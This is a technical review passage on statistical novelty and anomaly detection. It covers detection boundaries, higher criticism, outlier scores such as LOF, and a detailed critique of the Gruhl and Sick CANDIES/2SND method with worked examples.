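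A learned density that is considered accurate can be wrong by several times the size of a dense-region signal. *Weakly supervised anomaly detection with event-level variables* (2025) trained a generative model of the background in particle collisions, then trained a classifier to tell real background events from generated ones. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.55, close to chance, and the model was judged good enough because the study's search still found the chosen signals. With a 2% share of the narrow process at 0, even the ideal classifier separates contaminated data from clean data with an AUROC of only 0.506. The two datasets have little in common, so this is a comparison of scale only.

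*How to pick the best anomaly detector?* (2025) warns that a detector chosen for how well it separates real data from modelled background may favour the regions where the model is worst. *Learning Multivariate New Physics* (2019) found that errors in the simulated background cause false positives, and that a 0.5% error in the momentum scale enlarged the apparent discrepancy even when a real signal was present.

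Statistical significance also doesn't establish what caused a signal. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recall that researchers using the BICEP2 telescope announced in 2014 that they had detected primordial gravitational waves, but astronomers later attributed the signal to dust in our galaxy. They also cite the OPERA experiment's 2011 measurement of neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light, which resulted from faulty timing equipment.

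Some model errors can be corrected. In *Learning New Physics from an Imperfect Machine*, D'Agnolo, Grosso and colleagues (2021) give each anticipated error an adjustable parameter, limit its value with separate measurements, and test whether any allowed setting explains the data. In their simulations, the correction cancelled the false signal that a wrong setting had produced, but the method requires somebody to have anticipated the error. In *Model-Agnostic Search for New Physics in the Presence of Imperfect Background*, Yi, Alison and Kuusela (2026) instead use shape to separate signal from background error, assuming that a real signal is concentrated while the error varies gradually. That would suit the narrow process at 0, but not a novel process as broad as the model's own errors.

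Another option is to assume only that the known distribution is symmetric, as some tests mentioned in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) do. These tests can't detect a novel process at the centre of that distribution, because the mixture is then symmetric too.

### The size of the reference sample

Even without a wrong model, a detector has to estimate b from a finite reference sample, a set of readings known to contain no novel process. With m reference readings, the estimate has its own variance of b(1 − b)/m. The two sources of chance variation add, so the n in the sample-size formula becomes an effective sample size:

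1/n_eff = 1/n + 1/m

Since n_eff is always smaller than m, a reference sample of fewer than 19,500 readings can never give an expected excess of three standard deviations in the dense case. With 10,000 reference readings, the expected excess stays below 2.1. To reach three, the detector needs about 90,000 new readings with a reference sample of 25,000, and about 24,000 with a reference sample of 100,000. Canonero and Cowan point out that if nothing constrains the background, no count could rule out the known process, because a larger background would explain any number of events.

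A much smaller reference sample can be enough in a sparse region. Suppose 1,200 reference readings include none beyond 4, and the next 150 include three. If the known process had produced all 1,350 readings, each of those three would have had a one-in-nine chance of falling in the recent batch. The chance of all three falling there would be 1 in 729, which corresponds to about three standard deviations. This calculation assumes nothing about the shape of the known distribution.

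Very small reference samples make novelty hard to detect even in sparse regions. *Beyond Validity* (2026) gives the example of a region with 5% of the target data but only 0.05% of the reference distribution. A reference sample of 500 has a 78% chance of containing nothing from that region, in which case it can't show whether readings there are rare or new.

Contamination of the reference sample also weakens the signal. If the narrow process already supplied 1% of the reference readings and now supplies 2%, the excess is half what it would be with a clean reference sample, and the dense case needs four times as much data. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that contamination usually makes outlier tests too cautious, because the hidden outliers have high scores and make other high scores look ordinary. When outliers have lower scores than known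 data, contamination can instead cause extra false alarms. The narrow process at 0 produces such low-scoring outliers if the score is distance from the centre.

Gerber, Polyanskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*, studied a more favourable setting in which the tester also has samples of the novel process. They proved that the number of new observations must still grow with 1/ε² for the hardest distributions in a broad class. Their method lets extra new data replace some reference data once both samples exceed a certain size. They observed this trade-off when searching for simulated Higgs bosons and for computer-generated images hidden among photographs.

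### The detection boundary

The quadratic rule and the linear one are two ends of a general theory of sparse mixtures. Yuri Ingster worked out its central result, and Donoho and Jin restated it with a practical test. The known process is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The novel process has the same spread but is centred at μ. To see what happens as data accumulate, the theory ties both the share and the centre to n:

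ε = n^(−β), μ = √(2r ln n)

The exponent β measures rarity. At β = 1/2 there are √n novel readings, and at β = 1 there is about one. The number r measures distance, and at r = 1 the novel centre is about as far out as the largest of n known readings. Detection is possible for large n when r exceeds the boundary

ρ*(β) = β − 1/2, for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for 3/4 < β < 1

and impossible when r is below it. Impossible here means that the false positive rate and the miss rate of any test add up to nearly 1, as they would for a coin toss.

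The formula changes at β = 3/4 because the most informative readings are different on either side of that value. For rarer groups, the largest readings provide the evidence, and a test that looks only at the maximum does as well as any. For more common groups near the boundary, Donoho and Jin found that it is best to count readings above 2μ, even though novel readings are most common around μ. Both known and novel readings are scarce above 2μ, but the number of known readings falls faster.

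Their test, higher criticism, saves the user from having to choose where to count. It takes its name from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students about a young psychologist who was proud of 11 significant results at the 5% level, out of 250 tests, when chance alone would give 12.5. Higher criticism makes that comparison at every level up to some limit α₀ and keeps the largest discrepancy:

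HC = max √n (F(α) − α) / √(α(1 − α))

where F(α) is the fraction of p-values at or below α. Above the boundary it succeeds wherever the likelihood ratio test does, without knowing β or r. On the boundary itself it can have no power at all, according to *Detectability of nonparametric signals* (2017).

In the running example, the p-values would have to measure closeness to the centre, because the narrow process's readings are among the least significant under ordinary p-values.

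*Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (2012) covers novel processes with their own standard deviation σ, which connects the theory to the example. Detection is possible when β is below a limit β*, where

β* = 1/2 + r/(2 − σ²), if 2√r + σ² ≤ 2

β* = 1 − (1 − √r)²/σ², if 2√r + σ² > 2 and r < 1

β* = 1, if r ≥ 1

Since ε = n^(−β), the number of readings needed grows roughly as ε^(−1/β*). A narrow process at the centre has r = 0 and β* = 1/2, so n grows as 1/ε². A process beyond the largest known readings has β* = 1, so n grows as 1/ε. A process centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 3 has β* = 8/9, so halving its share ε multiplies the number of readings needed by only 2.2. Its centre is in the densest part of the known data, but enough of its readings fall in the sparse region to reveal it.

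These results describe very large samples, which can be larger than anyone could collect. Donoho and Jin worked through a case with β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, which is above the boundary. Even with ten billion observations, the expected signal was 2.3 standard deviations, while higher criticism typically reaches about 2.5 by chance.

Recent work has tested how widely the theory applies. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) shows that leaving out the less extreme significance levels reduces power only slightly, but leaving out the most extreme ones makes the rarest groups undetectable. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) adapts higher criticism to p-values that aren't independent because they all come from one reference sample. *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (2026) finds the same boundary in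 a classification problem where only a few measurements are informative, provided the number of classes grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of measurements. *Sharp minimax risks and phase transitions in sparse submatrix detection* (2026) shows when it is possible to detect a hidden block of raised values in a table. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to give equally good tests for data with several dimensions.

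### Detecting a group without identifying its members

Detecting that some readings are novel takes less evidence than identifying which ones are. At μ, the centre of the novel readings, the likelihood ratio is e^(μ²/2) = nʳ. The prior odds of novelty are about n^(−β), so the odds that a reading at μ is novel are about n^(r−β). If r is less than β, such a reading is still more likely to be known than novel. Detection requires only that r exceed ρ*(β), which is always smaller than β.

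Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, show that between these two limits, no method of labelling individual readings does appreciably better than labelling none of them novel. Its mistakes are about as numerous as the novel readings themselves. For a million readings, the formulas give these rough thresholds:

| Novel readings in a million | Centre at which the group becomes detectable | Centre at which most members become identifiable |
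|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

Donoho and Jin simulated a case in this zone, with 1,000 novel readings centred at 2.04 hidden among a million. Beyond 4.07, twice the novel mean, the known process should produce about 23 readings and the novel one adds about 21. That excess is 4.3 standard deviations, compared with 3.4 when counting everything beyond 2.04. About half of the 44 readings beyond 4.07 are novel, but a reading is more likely to be novel than known only if it exceeds 4.4, and only about 9 of the 1,000 novel readings do.

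A few novel readings stand out in that simulation. In a narrower zone, where β is below 3/4 and r lies between β − 1/2 and (1 − √(1 − β))², even the largest readings don't reveal the novel group. Standard procedures for listing suspicious observations while limiting false discoveries have no power there, but higher criticism still detects the group.

The same is true of the narrow process at 0, which lies in a dense region. When its excess reaches three standard deviations, about 7,670 readings lie within 0.5 of the centre, and about 350 of them are novel. More readings would strengthen the evidence for the group, but the probability that any single reading is novel would still be at most 6.4%.

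Estimating the size of a group of outliers is an intermediate step between detecting the group and identifying its members. Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2023), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, compute a lower bound on the number of outliers in a sample without having to identify them. Their method was much more informative than a standard method that looks for outliers one at a time when both were applied to test sets of 10,000 simulated particle collisions.

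The counting example gives a simple bound of this kind. The excess fraction is ε(s − b), and s can't exceed 1, so ε must be at least the excess divided by 1 − b. The expected excess of 0.0104 gives a minimum share of 1.7%, and the true share is 2%. After 19,500 readings, allowing for chance variation at 90% confidence lowers that minimum to about 1%. The earlier comparison of a 2% and a 4% share showed that the readings set no upper limit on the share.

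## Detecting a new process in a sparse region

A new process is easier to detect far from the known ones, partly because the detector doesn't need to know the new process's distribution. In a sparse region, p(x) is so small that the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is large for almost any process that produces readings there. Any score that rises as the known data thin out will therefore work reasonably well.

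### Scores for a single reading

The low-density rule is the simplest option, but its threshold is hard to set because a density isn't a probability. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2013), in *Extending the Generalised Pareto Distribution for Novelty Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces*, convert the density into the probability that a reading from a known process would have a density at least as low. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as floods and record insurance claims. The tails of most distributions approach a generalised Pareto distribution, so a detector can fit one to the lowest densities and extrapolate. Density is a single number however many sensors there are, so the method also works for complicated models, such as the 400-component mixture in their study of hospital patients.

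The engineer then sets the threshold according to how many false alarms are acceptable. At 1,000 readings a day, one false alarm in 100 days means one in 100,000 readings. For a known process with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the threshold is 4.42 from zero. A novel process centred at 5 with standard deviation 0.3 has 97% of its readings beyond that threshold.

Other detectors work without a density model. One is the nearest-neighbour score, which is the distance from a reading to its k-th nearest training reading. *RIFT* (2026) describes it as attractively simple but computationally intensive in many dimensions without an approximate index.

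A single distance threshold has trouble when some known processes are more tightly packed than others. In 2000, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, gave an example with a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the tight one. The stray is closer to the tight cluster than points in the loose cluster are to each other, so any distance rule that flags it also flags much of the loose cluster. Their local outlier factor (LOF) instead compares a reading's surroundings with those of its neighbours. For a reading x and a neighbour o, define

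reach(x, o) = max{distance from o to its own k-th neighbour, distance from x to o}

The local density of x is 1 divided by the average of reach(x, o) over its k nearest neighbours. The LOF is the average local density of those neighbours divided by the local density of x. Taking the maximum in the first step smooths out chance variation among very close points. The stray point gets a high LOF because its neighbours have a much higher local density than it does.

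A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary directly. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* describes the aim as finding a simple region, with a chosen probability that a known reading falls outside it. The method fits a function that is positive inside the region and negative outside, using a possibly small subset of the training readings. Clifton and colleagues note that this subset usually comes from the tail of the known data.

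In this example, the detectors use 1,000 training readings from the known process, with k set to 10. The distances and LOF values are approximate because they depend on the sample.

| Detector | What it returns | Reading at 0 | Reading at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | p(x) | 0.40 | 0.0000015 |
| Extreme value | Probability that a known reading has so low a density | 1 | 0.0000006 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the tenth-nearest training reading | 0.013 | 2.7 |
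| LOF | Neighbours' local density relative to the reading's own | 1 | 7 |
| One-class boundary | Sign of the fitted function | Positive (inside) | Negative (outside) |

In the middle of the dense region, every detector returns an ordinary result. Breunig and colleagues proved that this must happen for LOF. If the largest reach distance in a cluster is 1.2 times the smallest, every reading deep inside the cluster has an LOF between 0.83 and 1.2.

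That proof applies to any cluster, including a novel one. Once more than k readings from a fault enter the reference data, they become each other's nearest neighbours, so their nearest-neighbour distances shrink and their LOF drops towards 1. Both scores therefore need reference data that exclude the new process, even when that process is far from everything known.

### How the detectors compare

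Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MacrOData*, compared 14 detectors on 2,446 datasets, with only known data for training. They ranked the detectors by AUROC on each dataset and averaged the ranks, so lower is better. An ensemble of Gaussian mixtures, which averages the log density from several fitted mixtures, had the best average rank, 4.76. OutFormer, a neural network pretrained on synthetic data that needs no fitting to a new dataset, averaged 4.97, but it did better than the mixtures in a statistical test that also took account of the size of the differences. Nearest-neighbour distance averaged 6.22, LOF 6.41 and the one-class support vector machine 8.91. A density threshold is therefore still close to the best available method if the density model is good, although the ensemble is slow to fit.

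The comparison favours novelties that can be separated from known data. In the synthetic datasets built from Gaussian mixtures, a point counts as an outlier only if it lies outside the contour that holds 90% of the known distribution. For the 790 datasets of real faults, frauds and similar anomalies, Ding and colleagues kept only those in which a classifier trained with labels reached an AUROC of at least 0.6. This filter sensibly removes meaningless labels, but it also removes cases where a new process overlaps almost completely with a known one.

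They make a related criticism of ADBench, the older standard benchmark of 57 datasets. Its outliers mostly resemble Gaussian noise that stands out across many features at once, which suits nearest-neighbour distance. *From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OutFormer beat nearest-neighbour distance on 49% of the ADBench datasets and lost on 32%, a difference that just missed the usual 5% significance level.

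### From suspicious readings to a process

All of these detectors judge readings one at a time. Gruhl and Sick object that most methods stop there and throw away the relations between suspicious readings, which could show that a new process exists and what it looks like. Their two-stage novelty detector, 2SND, keeps those relations. It starts from a fitted Gaussian mixture and handles each new reading as follows:

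1. It checks whether the reading lies within the α-boundary of any component. If so, it classifies the reading as usual and takes no further action. The default α is 95%.
2. Otherwise the reading is suspicious and goes into a buffer, which holds 100 readings by default. If the buffer is full, the oldest reading drops out.
3. The detector finds the nearest other reading in the buffer. If that reading is within a linking distance d, 2 by default, the two join the same cluster. The cluster then spreads to every buffered reading within d, and onwards through their neighbours, so one new reading can merge two clusters.
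4. When a cluster reaches a minimum size, 10 by default, the detector reports a novel process.
5. It fits a new Gaussian mixture to the cluster and adds it to the old one, adjusting the weights so that they still sum to one. If a new component closely matches an existing one, which can happen when a process emerges near a boundary, it fuses the two. It then deletes the cluster from the buffer.

After the last step, readings from the new process fall inside a known component, so the model no longer flags them as suspicious. If the mixture also serves as a classifier, the new component needs a label. A human expert can provide one, or the system can generate a new name automatically.

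Clustering works because readings from one process keep landing near each other, while scattered noise doesn't. Suppose the buffer holds 80 stray readings spread evenly over a plane of area 400, and 20 from a fault with a standard deviation of 1 on each of two sensors. With a linking distance of 1, a stray has about 0.6 other strays within that distance, so chains of ten are rare. A fault reading has about four fault neighbours, so a cluster of ten forms easily. The default distance of 2 works only for data on a suitable scale. Here it would give each stray about 2.5 stray neighbours, and false clusters would form fairly often.

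Gruhl and Sick demonstrated this robustness with noise spread uniformly over the plane. Outliers from known processes are harder to handle because they concentrate just outside the α-boundary. In two dimensions, a component's density at that boundary is 1 − α times its density at the centre. Suppose there are three equally common known processes and a fault of the same width that supplies 2% of readings. With α at 95%, known readings just outside each boundary are about 80% as dense as the fault's readings at its centre. They could link into a ring around the component and trigger a false report. Raising α to 99.9% reduces that figure to under 2%, and a fault 7.2 standard deviations from the nearest known centre still has nearly all its readings outside the boundary.

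A stricter test for clusters also helps. The OLINDDA algorithm of Spinosa, de Carvalho and Gama (2009) repeatedly clusters the examples that its current model doesn't explain, and accepts a cluster only if it is cohesive and representative enough. It can then merge similar clusters into one concept. In their experiments, the accepted clusters corresponded to real classes, and the algorithm ignored outliers. Some other stream methods create a new model unit as soon as a single reading lands far from the existing ones. Bouguelia, Nowaczyk and Payberah (2018), in *An adaptive algorithm for anomaly and novelty detection in evolving data streams*, warn that such methods are more prone to modelling noise.

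### The network intrusion study

Gruhl and Sick tested CANDIES, which combines 2SND with separate detectors for dense regions, on the KDD Cup 1999 collection of network connections. They ran five scenarios, each with a different attack: ipsweep, neptune, nmap, satan and smurf. Each scenario began with 10,000 ordinary background connections, followed by 10,000 connections of which a quarter were attacks, and ended with 5,000 more background connections. They reduced the 41 features to 6 and trained the initial mixtures only on background traffic.

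The older detector used for comparison keeps one running total, starting at 1. Each reading inside the α-boundary adds a little to the total, and each reading outside subtracts more. These changes cancel on average when nothing new is happening. The detector reports novelty when the total falls below 0.2.

| Average over five attacks | CANDIES | Older detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack observations before detection | 46.5 | 1,094.6 |
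| Classification accuracy | 97.2% | 91.4% |
| Components added to the mixture | 3.2 | 6.6 |

CANDIES detected every attack faster, needing between 19 observations for satan and 85 for nmap. A fixed classifier that had seen the attacks in training reached an accuracy of 98.4%, so learning them as they appeared reduced accuracy only slightly.

Gruhl and Sick attribute the speed to clustering in sparse regions, but they don't report separate results for the dense-region detectors, so the study provides little evidence about dense regions. The size of the advantage depends on how the older detector was tuned. Its step size was 0.001, and a step ten times as large would have brought the total down about ten times as fast but caused more false alarms. Attacks made up a quarter of the traffic while they lasted, compared with 2% in the running example.

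Gruhl and Sick acknowledge that the dataset has serious flaws that make it unsuitable for evaluating real intrusion detection systems, but they consider it adequate for testing whether a method can detect new processes. They also treated discrete features as nearly continuous so they could fit Gaussians to them. The results are decent evidence that grouping suspicious observations can work better than a slow running total, though they are weak evidence of how well either method would work on a modern network.

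### Where sparse-region detectors fail

Sparse regions contain few known data, so a detector has little from which to learn the tail of the known distribution. In 1,000 readings from a Gaussian, about three lie more than 3 standard deviations from the centre, and there is a 1% chance that any lies beyond the threshold of 4.42. A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom has a similar bell shape but heavier tails. If the known process followed that distribution with the same standard deviation, it would cross the threshold about 2.3 times a day instead of once in 100 days.

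Fitting the tail separately helps, but Clifton and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing where the tail starts. A very extreme cut-off leaves too few readings to fit the curve reliably, while a milder one leaves more readings, but the generalised Pareto formula no longer describes them well. The second stage of 2SND makes a poor cut-off less harmful, since a few extra stray readings only take up space in the buffer unless they cluster.

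Distances become less informative as the number of sensors grows. If a known process has a standard deviation of 1 on each of D independent sensors, two of its readings are typically about √(2D) apart, and that distance has a standard deviation of about 1 however large D is. With 100 sensors, about 95% of pairs are 12 to 16 apart. If a new process differs by 5 standard deviations on just one sensor, its readings are typically 15.0 from a known reading, compared with 14.1 between two known readings. The same shift would be obvious on that sensor alone. Extra sensors helped in the earlier ten-sensor example because the novel process differed on all of them.

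Clustering also becomes harder as the number of sensors grows. If each sensor has a standard deviation of 1, a linking distance of 2 connects 63% of the pairs of readings from a new process when there are two sensors, 8% when there are six and 0.4% when there are ten. With ten sensors, twenty readings from the same fault would hardly ever form a cluster, so the linking distance has to increase with the number of sensors.

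In the 2,446-dataset comparison, Ding and colleagues found that simple detectors ranked above deep neural networks on real anomalies, whether or not a dataset had more than 100 features. The simple detectors' average lead fell from 2.6 places to 1.7 on the datasets with more features, which fits the idea that distance and density scores degrade more when there are many features. Ranks are relative, so the smaller lead doesn't show how much accuracy either kind of detector lost.

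A rare process can also produce readings too slowly to form a cluster before the buffer drops them. Suppose a fault far from the known processes supplies 0.1% of readings, and α is 95%. About 5% of readings are suspicious, so a buffer of 100 covers roughly the last 2,000 readings, two of which came from the fault. The fault produces ten every 10,000 readings on average, but the buffer drops the early ones long before the tenth arrives, so running the machine for longer barely helps. The fault is likely to fill a cluster of ten only if it supplies more than about 0.55% of readings.

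A buffer of 1,000 would hold about 20 of the fault's readings, along with 980 strays that could form false clusters. Bouguelia and colleagues note more generally that the right window length depends on the speed and type of change, which are usually unknown. Raising α to 99.9% works better here. Only about 0.2% of readings are then suspicious, so the original buffer covers the last 50,000 readings and about half its contents come from the fault. But raising α also enlarges the dense region, where 2SND ignores every reading. With two sensors, the region's radius around each known centre grows from 2.45 to 3.72 standard deviations.

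## Testing whether recent data still fit a dense component

CANDIES has a separate detector, a whole-sample test, for the readings that 2SND ignores. Each component of the mixture has its own copy, which keeps a window of the component's latest readings and checks whether their distances from the centre still follow the distribution that the component predicts.

Gruhl and Sick chose distances because they wanted a test fast enough to run after every new reading. They considered direct measures of the difference between two distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, too slow for data from many sensors. The Mahalanobis distance reduces a reading to one number however many sensors there are, and its distribution for a Gaussian component is already known. But it discards the direction from the centre to the reading, which causes the detector's worst blind spot.

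### Rings of equal probability

The detector divides the space around a component's centre into λ rings, with boundaries set so that each ring should contain 1/λ of the component's readings. With two sensors, ring i ends at a squared distance of −2 ln(1 − i/λ). For four rings, the boundaries are 0.76, 1.18 and 1.67 standard deviations from the centre, and the outermost ring has no outer edge.

If the window holds ω readings, each ring should contain about e = ω/λ of them. Writing b_i for the actual count in ring i, Pearson's chi-squared statistic is

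t = Σ (b_i − e)² / e

Suppose a window of 100 readings has four rings, so e is 25. Counts of 24, 27, 22 and 27 give a t of 0.72. Counts of 40, 22, 18 and 20 give a t of 12.3. When only the known process is running, t approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with λ − 1 degrees of freedom, so its average is about λ − 1. With four rings, t should then exceed 11.3 only 1% of the time, so the detector would report novelty for the second set of counts. After each new reading, the detector drops the oldest one and recalculates t.

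Gruhl and Sick first tried this on a single component with 12 rings and a window of 50. Three novel processes appeared one after another, the last close to the component's centre, and t rose well above its critical value each time. It also slightly exceeded that value at times when nothing new was happening, so they smoothed t by averaging its latest 100 values.

The test depends on the component being Gaussian. When Gruhl and Sick fitted a Gaussian to 1,000 readings spread evenly over a square, t was almost always above the critical value. Each of the 12 rings should receive 8.3% of the readings, but a uniform square puts only about 4.6% in the innermost ring and 1.7% in the outermost. They corrected this by sorting the training readings by distance and placing the boundaries so that each ring contains the same number. The smoothed t then stayed below the critical value, both for this data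 and for uniform data from five sensors.

Learned boundaries also helped with background noise, which had shifted the whole curve of t upwards. After the adjustment, the three novel processes still raised t above the critical value, though by less than without noise. This works only if the training data contain the same noise.

### Several components and the sparse-region detector

In a mixture, the detector must assign each reading to one component's window. Where components overlap, the reading's source is unknown, so CANDIES picks a component at random, with probabilities proportional to the component densities at that point. If one component has a density of 0.12 there and another has 0.04, the reading has a 75% chance of going to the first component's window.

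Joining this test to 2SND requires a further change. Readings outside every α-boundary go to 2SND and never reach a window, so the outer rings would look empty even on a healthy machine. Gruhl and Sick solve this by setting λ = 1/(1 − α). With α at 95% there are 20 rings, and the outermost ring is exactly the part of the component beyond its boundary. The test leaves that ring out, expects ω/(λ − 1) readings in each of the other 19, and uses 18 degrees of freedom, which gives a critical value of 34.8. (The published formula sums over only 18 rings, but 18 degrees of freedom fit a sum over all 19, so this looks like an indexing slip.)

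The other defaults follow from the number of rings. The window holds 5λ readings, or 100, and the moving average covers twice as many values of t. Gruhl and Sick point out that 2SND's buffer can be viewed as an outermost ring that all the components share.

### Tests on the clouds data

"Clouds" is a widely used artificial dataset with 5,000 readings in two dimensions. Gruhl and Sick trained a mixture with four components, one for each known process, on four fifths of the data. They ran the detectors on the rest, which contained no novel process, and the combined novelty measure stayed below its threshold.

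They then trained the mixture on 2,000 readings and mixed 400 readings from two novel processes into the remaining 3,000. Both novel processes overlapped the known ones. The first appeared after about 1,000 readings and the second after about 2,200, and the measure rose above its threshold during both. This was a fairly easy test, because novel readings made up about a sixth of the stream, on average, after the first 1,000. Gruhl and Sick show the curves for these runs but don't report detection or false alarm rates over repeated runs.

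A third test used the full CANDIES method on data with two novel processes. One was in a sparse region, and 2SND detected it at about the time it appeared. The other, which shared much of its range with two known processes, began after about 2,000 readings, but the dense-region measure did not cross its threshold until around 2,150. Gruhl and Sick attribute the delay "most likely" to random assignment, which scatters the novel readings over several windows.

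Scattering weakens the signal. Suppose four known processes are equally common and a novel one supplies 10% of all readings. The novel readings make up 31% of a window if they all go to the same one, but only 18% of each if they divide equally between two. The average excess in t grows with the square of this share, so dividing the readings cuts the excess in each window to about a third. Some delay would occur even without scattering. If this test used a window of 50, as the earlier ones did, and each component received a quarter of the readings, replacing a window's contents would take about 200 readings.

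The combined measure can add to the delay. It divides each component's t by the critical value, boosts values near 1, and takes the geometric mean over all components. A result of 1 or more indicates novelty. With the default settings and four components, the measure is only 0.78 if one component reaches its critical value while the others stay at their averages, and 1.07 if two reach it. The measure therefore works better for a process that lies between two components than for one that lies on top of a single component. The published boosting function also takes the logarithm of a negative number once t exceeds the critical value by more than 0.1%, so a program must handle that case separately.

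### How much of the window must be novel

The clouds tests don't establish how small a novel process the detector can find, but we can calculate it for the default settings. Suppose a fraction f of a 100-reading window comes from a novel process whose readings all fall in one ring, while the known readings are spread evenly over the 19 rings. Each ring should hold 100/19, or 5.26, readings. On average, the novel process's ring holds 100f × 18/19 more than that, and each of the other 18 rings holds 100f/19 fewer. Squaring these differences, dividing by 5.26 and adding them up gives 1,800f². Chance variation contributes another 18(1 − f²), so

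average t = 18 + 1,782f²

This reaches 34.8 when f is 9.7%. About ten of the 100 readings must be novel, which raises the count in their ring from about 5 to about 14.

That is the most favourable case, because spreading the same novel readings over several rings lowers the average t. The rings are also thin. With two sensors, the ring that starts at the median distance (1.18 standard deviations from the centre) is only 0.09 standard deviations wide, so a process would have to produce a very tight clump of readings to stay inside it.

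For any other process, the calculation uses the chi-squared divergence χ² from the earlier sample-size formula, worked out from the fraction of novel readings in each ring:

average t = 18 + 99f²χ²

A process confined to one ring has a χ² of 18. The narrow process at 0 in the running example spreads over about a dozen rings and has a χ² of only 1.29, so it must supply 36% of the readings in the window before the average t reaches the critical value of 34.8. At a 2% share, it raises the average t from 18 to 18.05, and the window would have to hold about 33,000 readings for the average to reach the critical value.

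Using a separate window for each component helps. If ten known processes are equally common and a novel one's readings all fall within one component, a 2% share of all readings becomes about 17% of that component's window. That is enough to reveal a tight clump, but less than half the share needed to detect the narrow process.

Fewer rings would make the test better at detecting broad changes and worse at detecting tight clumps. With four rings and the same window of 100, the minimum detectable share falls from 36% to 26% for the narrow process but rises from 9.7% to 17% for a process in one ring. The user can't choose the number of rings freely, because CANDIES ties it to α. Raising α to 99.9%, which made rare faults easier to detect in sparse regions, would produce 1,000 rings and a window of 5,000. The narrow process would then have to make up about 12% of the window to be detected, compared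 with about 5% with 20 rings and the same window.

### A process at the right distances

Gruhl and Sick argue that if a novel process differs from the component in its mean or covariance, the readings in the window will no longer match the component, and the difference should be measurable. That is true of the readings, but the detector keeps only their distances.

In a machine with two sensors and one round component, a novel process might produce readings only to the right of the centre, but at distances that follow the same distribution as those of known readings. Every ring then receives its usual fraction of readings, so the average t stays at 18 even if the novel process supplies the whole window, and lengthening the window doesn't change that. This is one of the undetectable alternatives in Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1, with distance as the score. Counting the readings on each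 side would reveal the change quickly, because the known process has less than a 1% chance of putting seven readings in a row on the right.

An ordinary Gaussian can be almost as hard to detect as a half-disc of readings. Suppose the known component has a standard deviation of 1 on each sensor, and the novel process has a standard deviation of 0.71 on each and is centred 1 higher on the first sensor. The shift increases distances from the known centre and the smaller spread reduces them. Here the two effects cancel, so the average squared distance is 2 for both processes. Only 3.4% of the novel readings fall outside the 95% boundary, compared with 5% of the known ones, so 2SND receives fewer suspicious readings than usual. Even if the novel process supplied all 100 readings in the window, the average t would be only about 20. The mean of those readings on the first sensor, however, would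 typically be about 10 standard errors from normal.

We can measure the lost information with χ², since the number of readings needed is inversely proportional to it. For this process, the full two-sensor readings have a χ² of 1.60, while their distances alone have a χ² of 0.024, so discarding direction multiplies the number of readings needed by more than 60. Even a crude use of direction, counting the readings to the left and right of centre, has a χ² of 0.71, nearly half that of the full readings.

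Dividing the space in other ways would remove this blind spot. Carrera (2019) monitors multivariate streams with histograms built by QuantTree, an algorithm that divides the space by splitting on one sensor's values at a time. The method doesn't assume a particular shape for the known distribution. Carrera found that combining several histograms reduces "detectability loss", the tendency of changes to become harder to detect as the number of dimensions grows. This loss also affects distances from a component's centre and distances between readings when a change affects only one sensor out of many.

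By Proposition 1, any fixed set of cells still has blind spots, but a change as simple as a shifted cluster is less likely to be one of them if the cells record direction.

### Unequal component weights

Random assignment can also raise t when nothing new is happening, because the detector assigns readings according to the component densities N_j(x) but leaves out the mixing weights π_j. If it included them, a reading at x would go to component j with probability π_j N_j(x)/p(x). Multiplying this by the density of known readings, p(x), gives π_j N_j(x), so the readings in the window would have exactly the shape of component j.

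Without the weights, known readings reach window j with density

N_j(x) × Σ π_k N_k(x) / Σ N_k(x)

The fraction is an average of the mixing weights in which the components densest at x count most. If all the weights are equal, the fraction is the same everywhere and causes no problem. If they differ, the fraction is close to π_j where component j dominates, but moves towards a neighbour's weight where the two components overlap. A rare component next to a common one therefore receives too many readings on the side facing its neighbour.

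For example, two round components might have a standard deviation of 1, centres 2 apart, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The rare component's window then receives about 28% of all readings instead of 10%, and 72% of the readings in that window come from the common process. The average t rises from 18 to about 21.5, and the false positive rate for an unsmoothed t rises from 1% to roughly 4%. With weights of 0.98 and 0.02, the average t is about 25 and the false positive rate is about 12%.

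The rings average over directions, which hides part of this distortion. A test that recorded direction would be more sensitive to it, so the assignment rule would first need to be corrected by multiplying each density by its weight. Another option is to assign the training readings by the same unweighted rule and learn the ring boundaries from the result, so that the expected counts include the distortion.

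### Window length, false alarms and delay

Even when readings are assigned correctly, the 1% false positive rate applies to a single test, and the detector runs a test after every reading. If a healthy machine produces 1,000 dense-region readings a day, ten tests a day will exceed the critical value on average. These false alarms come in bunches because successive windows share 99 of their 100 readings. Even if we count only ten non-overlapping windows a day, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.6% a day and 95% over 30 days.

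Smoothing solves most of this problem. On healthy data, a single t has a standard deviation of about 6, and an average of 200 successive values has a standard deviation of about 3.2. The critical value is therefore 5.2 standard deviations above the average instead of 2.8, and false alarms become very rare. (The published pseudocode compares the unsmoothed t with the critical value, although the experiments show both curves and the default settings include the moving average.)

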